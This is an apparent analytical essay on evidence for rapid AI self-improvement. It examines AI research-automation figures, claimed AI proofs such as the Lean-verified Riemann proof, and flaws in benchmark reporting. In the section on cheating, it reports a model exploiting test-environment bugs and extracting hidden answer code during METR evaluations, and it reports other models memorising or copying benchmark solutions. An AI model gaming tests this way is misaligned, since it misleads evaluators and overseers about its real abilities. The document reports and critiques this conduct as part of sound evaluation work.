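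Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in compute has produced only linear gains in performance. However, whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Every 400 extra Elo points multiply a chess player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad's point still weakens Chalmers's argument, because "proportionate increases" in intelligence have no definite meaning without a scale. The growth model does better because it is based on research output, but it assumes that more capable AI produces proportionally more output, which Chan and colleagues admit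 is questionable.

Thorstad shows that nobody should assume an intelligence explosion by default, but not that $r$ is below 1. The available estimates mildly favour a value above 1.

### AI's share of AI research in 2026

More direct evidence comes from the companies where the feedback would start. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. report many of these companies' figures, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart of OpenAI researchers' spending on AI.

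| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Share of approved code that AI writes | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude chooses a better next research step than a person | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
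| Productivity gain that staff report | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain that technical workers report | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
| Share of research compute that goes to running coding models | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Median researcher's daily spending on AI | Near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

The first row is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, for which the company's own models rated the work. Outsiders can't check most of these numbers, but they are all consistent with each other, and AI is clearly doing much more of the research than it was a year earlier.

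None of them measures the pace of progress, though. Epoch's index of model capability kept rising with no obvious acceleration in the months when Anthropic's figure went from 1% to 26%. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly, the remaining 74% would still take people as long as before, so research would be about 35% faster. Such a change would be hard to see in a few months of data, especially since models released in August partly reflect research from the spring. Naam also finds slow growth in OpenAI's data on real research tasks, which is another reason for caution.

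Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, which is necessary for a software explosion but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose that a model gains one point on Epoch's index, and that this makes research $x$ percent more productive. They assume that $x$ percent more research eventually yields algorithms that are $x$ percent more efficient, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. From Epoch's data, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The original point therefore leads to $0.065x$ further points, and the process sustains itself only if

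$$0.065x > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad x > 15.$$

To estimate the real $x$, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, which is a gain of about 9% per point if spread evenly. At that rate, each point gained leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, so the gains shrink with each round. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than tenfold over the same 16 points. The true $x$ is probably below 9%, because the fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate and engineers' labour is only one input to research. METR's survey figure, a twofold gain, would give about 4%.

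The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, roughly the rate Chan and colleagues use, while research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 9%. At tenfold a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, it falls to 7%. The feedback could therefore be a quarter as strong as required or slightly stronger than required, depending on which published figures one uses. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

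The same paper estimates $x$ in a second way, which makes the threshold look further away. If companies spend sensibly, the share of the research budget that goes on running AI researchers shows how much those researchers contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that share by between 0.15 and 0.3 to get the gain in research per index point. At their threshold of 15%, AI researchers would take up at least half of the whole research budget, including the cost of experiments. No company has published its share. The $600 a day in Willison's chart comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days, which is probably a small part of what OpenAI spends per human researcher on salaries and experiments. But that figure is rising very fast, and both papers predict that the feedback will get stronger. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably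 approaching it.

Even if the feedback becomes strong enough, it may produce an AI that is superhuman only at some things. Finding a faster training algorithm is a task with a clear score, like much of programming and mathematics, and AI could improve quickly at such tasks without getting much better at running a company or judging a patient's symptoms. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The result would be too narrow to count as superintelligence, but it might lead there indirectly. A system optimized only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that lets models learn efficiently while in use, which is the ability Bostrom finds missing from current systems.

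## Mathematical and scientific results as evidence

Outsiders can't check most of what AI companies report about their own research, but they can check a mathematical proof. Its validity doesn't depend on who published it, even if the publisher is a company with a financial interest in the result. Until a forecast's date arrives, however, outsiders can judge it only by the forecaster's reasoning and track record.

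An announcement that an AI has made a discovery usually also implies that nobody had found the result before and that the AI found it without much help. Checking that the result is correct doesn't confirm either claim, and most disputes about AI discoveries have been about these claims. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

| Case | Claim | Who checked it, and how | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
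| Erdős problems, October 2025 | GPT-5 solved open problems | Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about them, recognised older solutions | Nothing, as the claim was false |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | A mathematician and Claude proved it | Dozens of volunteers, with several proof-checking programs | A complete readable account, and how much Claude did |
| Navier–Stokes problem and 722 manuscripts, September and October 2026 | OpenAI's AI solved a prize problem, then many others | Mathematicians, who are less confident so far, and a proof checker for many of the manuscripts | Possible errors, and how much OpenAI owed to earlier work |
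| Enzyme system, September 2026 | Claude helped to discover it | A group in Copenhagen described its own earlier work | Who found what |

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Bloom, of the University of Manchester, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom's site lists a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

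Refuting Weil's claim did not require finding a mathematical error. If OpenAI had translated all ten solutions into a formal language, a computer might well have accepted them, and his claim would still have been false. Finding a forgotten paper that uses different terminology is useful and often difficult, but it is a different ability from solving a problem that nobody has been able to solve.

### Checking the Riemann proof

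The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof on 20 November 2026, the day after the company listed its shares. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than a conventional paper.

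A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement. The volunteers had to check both that the proof in the code was valid and that it proved the Riemann hypothesis rather than something else.

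A small part of Lean called the kernel checks validity by testing every step against a fixed set of logical rules, whether a person or an AI thought of the step. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Several of these versions accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound. According to the full statement in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), volunteers ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, where any malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not have interfered.

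Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that a search found no "sorry", the keyword that lets a Lean user leave a step unproved.

A proof assistant's kernel can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem proved is the famous one. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean proof about the Riemann hypothesis that was "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, a reader quoted a line of the code with a comment calling it a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function. A valid proof about a placeholder does not establish anything about the primes.

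Alpöge avoided this problem by using a statement that other people had written. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the formal version in Mathlib, which experts had examined long before there was a proof to check. In ordinary notation it is

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \ne 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So every zero lies on a single vertical line, apart from the already known ones at the negative even numbers. The zeta function has no value at $s = 1$, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file containing none of Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that his library proves exactly this statement.

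A reader who still distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can use another check. Volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which holds for every whole number $n$ above 5,040:

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \ln \ln n.$$

Here $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the numbers that divide $n$, and $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577. For $n = 10{,}080$, the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,878. Mathematicians proved decades ago that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, although it doesn't involve the zeta function. Maier reports that the combined result passed a full check too.

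Some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, and early articles that describe the proof as unverified are out of date. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read and one of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favourable results.

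Commercial interest can do very little to distort this evidence, because anyone, including Anthropic's rivals, can download the code and run the checks. Quanta Magazine reports that Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of an earlier result of Alpöge's. The checkers gain some prestige when Lean certifies a famous theorem, but their funding doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. Lean lists a $10 million gift from Alex Gerko in 2025, split equally between the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative.

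Without such a check, mathematicians have to read the proof themselves, and they use the author's reputation to decide whether to bother. Michael Atiyah had won both top prizes in mathematics when he presented a five-page paper on the Riemann hypothesis in 2018. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Gizmodo that the proof was incorrect, or at best far from complete (*Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*).

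Alpöge's own note shows how much checking matters. Anyone could check the proof's code, which was correct, but nobody else could check his statement in the note that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers around the world repeated the figure. Business Standard reports that he later called it a joke and apologised. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

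### A proof that nobody understands

The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm it with full certainty. The objection about certainty applies to every long proof, since human referees miss mistakes too. Sutherland, whom Maier quotes, put the chance that anything is "fishy" at approximately zero.

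The complaint about understanding is fair. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his proofs because hardly anyone else could judge it, but he knew how the argument went. The check took half a year and confirmed the proof, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Alpöge, by contrast, admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of his own proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page account of its ideas with help from three AI systems, but some steps are missing. As of December, no journal had published a complete version that people can read, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

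The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for the problem. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, because it wrote the rules before modern AI, and that any award must wait until formal verification is complete. The rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians, so an award under those rules is at least two years away. Much of the delay is about procedure and credit, so it isn't a sign that the theorem is in doubt.

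The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who doesn't regard the result as mathematics at all. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. She may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but the result is still relevant to whether machines can outdo people.

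### How much of the proof was Claude's

Alpöge chose the general approach. It comes from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a setting that resembles the whole numbers but is easier to work in. The trick is to count points indirectly. Suppose that a polynomial of degree $D$, which isn't zero everywhere, vanishes at each of $N$ points, and does so $m$ times over at each one. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so

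$$Nm \le D, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad N \le D/m.$$

A polynomial with a low degree and a high $m$ gives a tight limit on $N$. Vanishing "$m$ times over" has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, so the new proof replaces it with a long chain of mathematical transformations. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Maier reads the same note as crediting Claude with finding the chain too. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

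*Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, comparing Alpöge and Claude to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse. It's hard to say how much Claude could have done alone. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis and had found a related result by accident. By mid-November there was a proof. Claude might have improved in between, Alpöge's direction might have made the difference, or Anthropic might have spent far more on computing. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that Alpöge has revealed neither his prompts nor his compute budget, and the version of Claude he used is unreleased, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

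On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it credible and without major gaps, but he supervised Masullo's doctorate, and nobody has checked the proof by computer. If it holds up, the problem was within reach of an unaided human, and Claude's advantage would be mostly speed, since the timeline in Alpöge's note covers only six weeks.

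### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's largest mathematical claim is less well supported. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and another of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 1 September 2026, amid rumours that Anthropic was about to solve a prize problem, OpenAI put a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing power to work on a group of problems. About a week later it announced that its AI agents had solved a "forced" version of Navier–Stokes, in which an outside force pushes on the fluid.

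The exact statement matters here too. Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem accepts a breakdown under a smooth outside force that meets certain conditions, so a result that uses such a force could qualify. But it would leave open whether a fluid can break down without one.

The history is also disputed. Alpöge had spent a year on a similar problem with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and they posted their own papers on the same day as OpenAI. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* relays a BBC report that mathematicians were sceptical partly because of claims that OpenAI had relied on earlier research more than it acknowledged. UA.News'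 *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which draws on the same BBC report, adds that people have not yet verified the solution with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) says that many come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the others. Alpöge called the release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history". His praise is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own would be, because he works for its main rival. But he could hardly have checked everything by then, since reading all the manuscripts would take a specialist about 14 years at a week each.

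Lean shortens that job but doesn't eliminate it. Experts had years to examine the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but for a new theorem, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's English version, and that the result is new and worth having. The Erdős episode is a good reason not to skip these checks.

### The enzyme dispute

No program can check a discovery in the natural sciences the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a mathematical proof. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

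Other laboratories can test whether the enzymes behave as described, but replicating the results wouldn't show who discovered what. That would require a record of what the Copenhagen researchers told Claude and what Claude had worked out before they did. If the researchers supplied the main finding, Claude's contribution may have been closer to GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems than to a discovery. But "helped to discover" is a much more modest claim than Weil's, and it could be true even if the researchers deserve most of the credit.

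### From theorems to general superintelligence

Even true and new results can give a misleading picture of an AI's ability, because companies choose which ones to announce. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run is useful because it includes the failures. On a fixed budget, it solved 2 of 68 problems, though with so few successes the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. At the observed rate, a company that tried a thousand problems would have about 29 solutions to publish, and someone who saw only those would think the AI far more reliable than it was. The number of manuscripts OpenAI published is also a poor measure of ability unless one knows how many problems the model attempted.

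Selection matters much less for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had singled it out long before any AI could attempt it, so nobody chose it because Claude had succeeded on it. One success is also enough to show that an AI can make a major contribution to a problem of that difficulty. A comparison with human mathematicians would require giving them the same problems and a comparable budget, so the result of 2 out of 68 doesn't show that AI is worse than they are.

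The harder question is how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. Suppose that a model has a 0.1% chance of solving some problem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. After $n$ attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n,$$

which is about 95% for $n = 3{,}000$. With a proof checker, the company can throw away the wrong answers and publish the right one. Without a checker, it has 3,000 answers, of which about three are correct, and no way to tell which. If each answer needs a week in a laboratory, one laboratory working through them in turn would take almost 58 years. The same model could therefore look like a genius in mathematics and be nearly useless in biology, with no difference in how well it reasons about either.

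Reinforcement learning works best when answers can be checked automatically, so the Riemann proof comes from the kind of field where current methods should do best. Alexandr Wang's argument that the rest is practical detail therefore needs evidence from other fields.

Globes reports that Bridson sees mathematics as an early sign of what is coming for the rest of science, and expects some breakthroughs to arrive decades sooner than researchers had thought. He may well be right about fields where tests are quick and cheap, such as software. Skills that a model learns from proofs might also carry over to slower fields, where better judgement would reduce the number of experiments it needs. However, the evaluations that models designed for METR were useless, so they give little sign of this so far.

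## Benchmark scores and companies' measurements of themselves

Most claims about AI come with a test score, and very few come with a proof that a computer can check. An accurate score can still mislead readers about what a model can do, because it depends on the software around the model, which of several runs the company reports, and whether the problems are sound and new to the model. Readers also need evidence that the test measures the ability it is named after.

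### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a press briefing "welcome to the AGI era", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published its own results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with a best score of 99.9% using one harness and 62.7% using another.

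The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so it rewards learning quickly as well as finishing. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public.

The two harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the standard harness, which discards the model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest part of the game record once the record passes 175,000 characters. The model can write notes to itself, but it has to choose what to record. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the private reasoning between moves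 and to condense a long history instead of cutting it off.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, on games that it doesn't publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

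Memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result with the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, before Astra came out. It found that the same two memory features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. It argued that its products use these features, so a test without them doesn't reflect real use. This seems fair, since a person who forgot everything except their own notes after each move would probably do badly too. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

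Astra scored 62.7% when playing under the same conditions as other models, and 99.9% when playing with the memory its maker designed for it. The higher score is arguably more relevant to whether superintelligence is feasible, because the definitions are about what a whole system can do. The lower score is the right one for measuring progress from one model to the next.

OpenAI's announcement compared scores from different harnesses. Its table puts Astra's 99.9% next to standard-harness scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and only a footnote mentions that Astra used a different harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without that caveat. The fair comparison with Sol is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise. The comparison with Opus 5 may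 be even more misleading. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness. Strands has an interest in showing that harnesses matter, and its result is comparable only if it used the same games. If it did, the 99.9% doesn't show that Astra is better than Opus 5.

Neither score supports Brockman's remark. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its games have fixed rules and definite goals. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". OpenAI's table also includes a broader measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Astra scored 61.2 on the version OpenAI used, barely more than Sol's 60.9 and less than the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Taken alone, those scores suggest very little progress, but they aren't conclusive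 either, because Artificial Analysis replaced that version with a harder one the next day.

### Picking the best number

OpenAI kept changing the scores in its announcement after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and then went back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath dropped from 87.8% to 78% before rising again. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and later became 99.9%. That is probably because OpenAI reports the best score at any effort, according to a note on its page, and ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort.

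Reporting the best of several runs inflates a score even if nobody cheats. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Suppose six settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of two points. On average, the highest of the six scores will be about 2.5 points above the true value. That could easily change which of two rival models comes first, but it can't explain a gap of 37 points between harnesses.

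Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that companies may rerun tests under different conditions because higher scores are better for marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI found the late changes unsurprising, since the model and the test settings often change in the last days before a launch. OpenAI reversed some of the most flattering changes, and others favoured Anthropic, so the changes seem at least as likely to be the result of haste as of a plan. Meta's Llama 4 is a worse case. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version of the model instead of the one it released, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

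Extra attempts can raise a score much more than noise does. On SRE-Bench, a test of reconstructing how a program works without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If each attempt had an independent 55.9% chance on every task, four attempts would have brought Sol to

$$1 - (1 - 0.559)^4 \approx 96\%.$$

The real figure is so much lower because Sol fails some tasks every time it tries them. OpenAI labels both figures clearly, but the score for one attempt is the better guide for a customer who can't tell which of four answers is correct.

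The same word can also mean different things in two tests. Astra's hallucination rate is 4.2% on OpenAI's internal benchmark and 51% on one from Artificial Analysis. Both figures may be accurate, but anyone who quotes either as "Astra's hallucination rate" has to explain what the test counted.

### Faulty problems and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability from 2024 until early 2026. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 public software projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see.

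OpenAI, which had created this version of the test, published an audit of it in February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole set. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the problem's description. Another problem described one bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

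Faults like these make scores too low, but the audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recite original fixes or details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. If 16% of the problems are nearly impossible to solve without having seen the answers, a model that hasn't seen them can't score much above 84%. The record was already 80.9%, and a model that scored 90% might have memorized more answers rather than become more skilled.

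OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and that human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

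The best model must therefore have passed many of the broken tasks. Solving every sound task would give it a score of only 66% to 73%, depending on whose count is right. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete solutions. Copying may explain other passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

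OpenAI has an interest in which tests the industry uses, so readers might suspect its audits. But it published examples from SWE-bench Verified that anyone can check, and the faults cast doubt on its own past scores as well. Faulty tests can also distort the trends that forecasters extrapolate. Epoch's index combines dozens of benchmarks, so one faulty test has little effect on it, but the index would rise too fast if models had seen the answers to many of those benchmarks.

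### Cheating and independence

A model can also cheat during the test itself. When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

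| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

At one doubling every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress. None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do, and discarding the attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out months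 earlier.

METR also concluded, based partly on scores from OpenAI, that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The FrontierMath case shows why such arrangements should be public. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on this set of unpublished problems, on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had apparently told its developer, Epoch AI, to keep this secret until the day of the announcement. Epoch then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. This doesn't show that o3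 had seen the answers. But the benchmark's main selling point was that no model could have seen them, and for OpenAI's models that depended on OpenAI following the agreement.

### How much faster people think they work

Companies also measure AI's usefulness by asking their staff. Anthropic's figure of a fourfold productivity gain is one such estimate, and experimental evidence suggests that these estimates can be badly wrong.

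*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run for METR, in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks from projects they knew well. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. They thought AI made them work 1.25 times as fast, when their real speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated their speed by about half. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold, though nobody knows whether their error is larger or smaller.

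The slowdown is out of date. In a later trial, METR (2026) found that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. AI had become so popular that METR could no longer measure its effect properly. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the real gains were probably larger.

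In early 2026 METR turned to a survey of 349 technical workers, which produced its estimate of a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. The same workers put their median gain in speed at threefold (METR, 2026). Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a polished dashboard for data that few people look at. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

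### An outside test of AI research

In most tests of whether AI can do AI research, a model tries to improve a score that a computer can calculate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without such a score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up or remember the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The two papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

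Both agents' papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the colleagues the team had surveyed in advance. They also started with hypotheses much like those of the human authors. But they rejected the ambitious ones within ten hours, based on small, weak experiments, and then spent days polishing what was left. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to the text. Both finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

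Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, another member of the team, also have a reputational stake in the result because they had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will come slowly. But the team released the reviews and most of the records, so others can judge how bad the work was. The study doesn't cover newer models such as Astra. It is compatible with Anthropic's finding that AI does 26% of the company's research and development work under high-level supervision, because much of that work may be engineering. But it counts against the idea that mid-2026 systems could run an intelligence explosion without human researchers.

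### Checking a reported score

It helps to find out who ran a test. ARC Prize tested Astra itself, so neither score relies on OpenAI's own reporting. OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark has no such independent check, and Reuel and Hardy complained that the accompanying technical document doesn't give the number of questions. Who paid for a test matters mainly because a sponsor might get to see the problems or prevent publication of a bad result, and readers can allow for this only if they know about the arrangement.

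Before seeing any results, testers should decide which harness to use, how many attempts to allow, how to treat cheating and what a high score would mean. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it would be unfair to accuse it of changing its standard in response to Astra. Kirgis and colleagues did change a rule midway, but they gave the agents 24 extra hours, which favoured the agents and so can't explain their failure.

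Ideally, outsiders could repeat every test and check its problems for faults, but once the problems are public, models may be trained on them. ARC Prize compromises by publishing its testing code and 25 sample games while withholding the games it uses for official scores.

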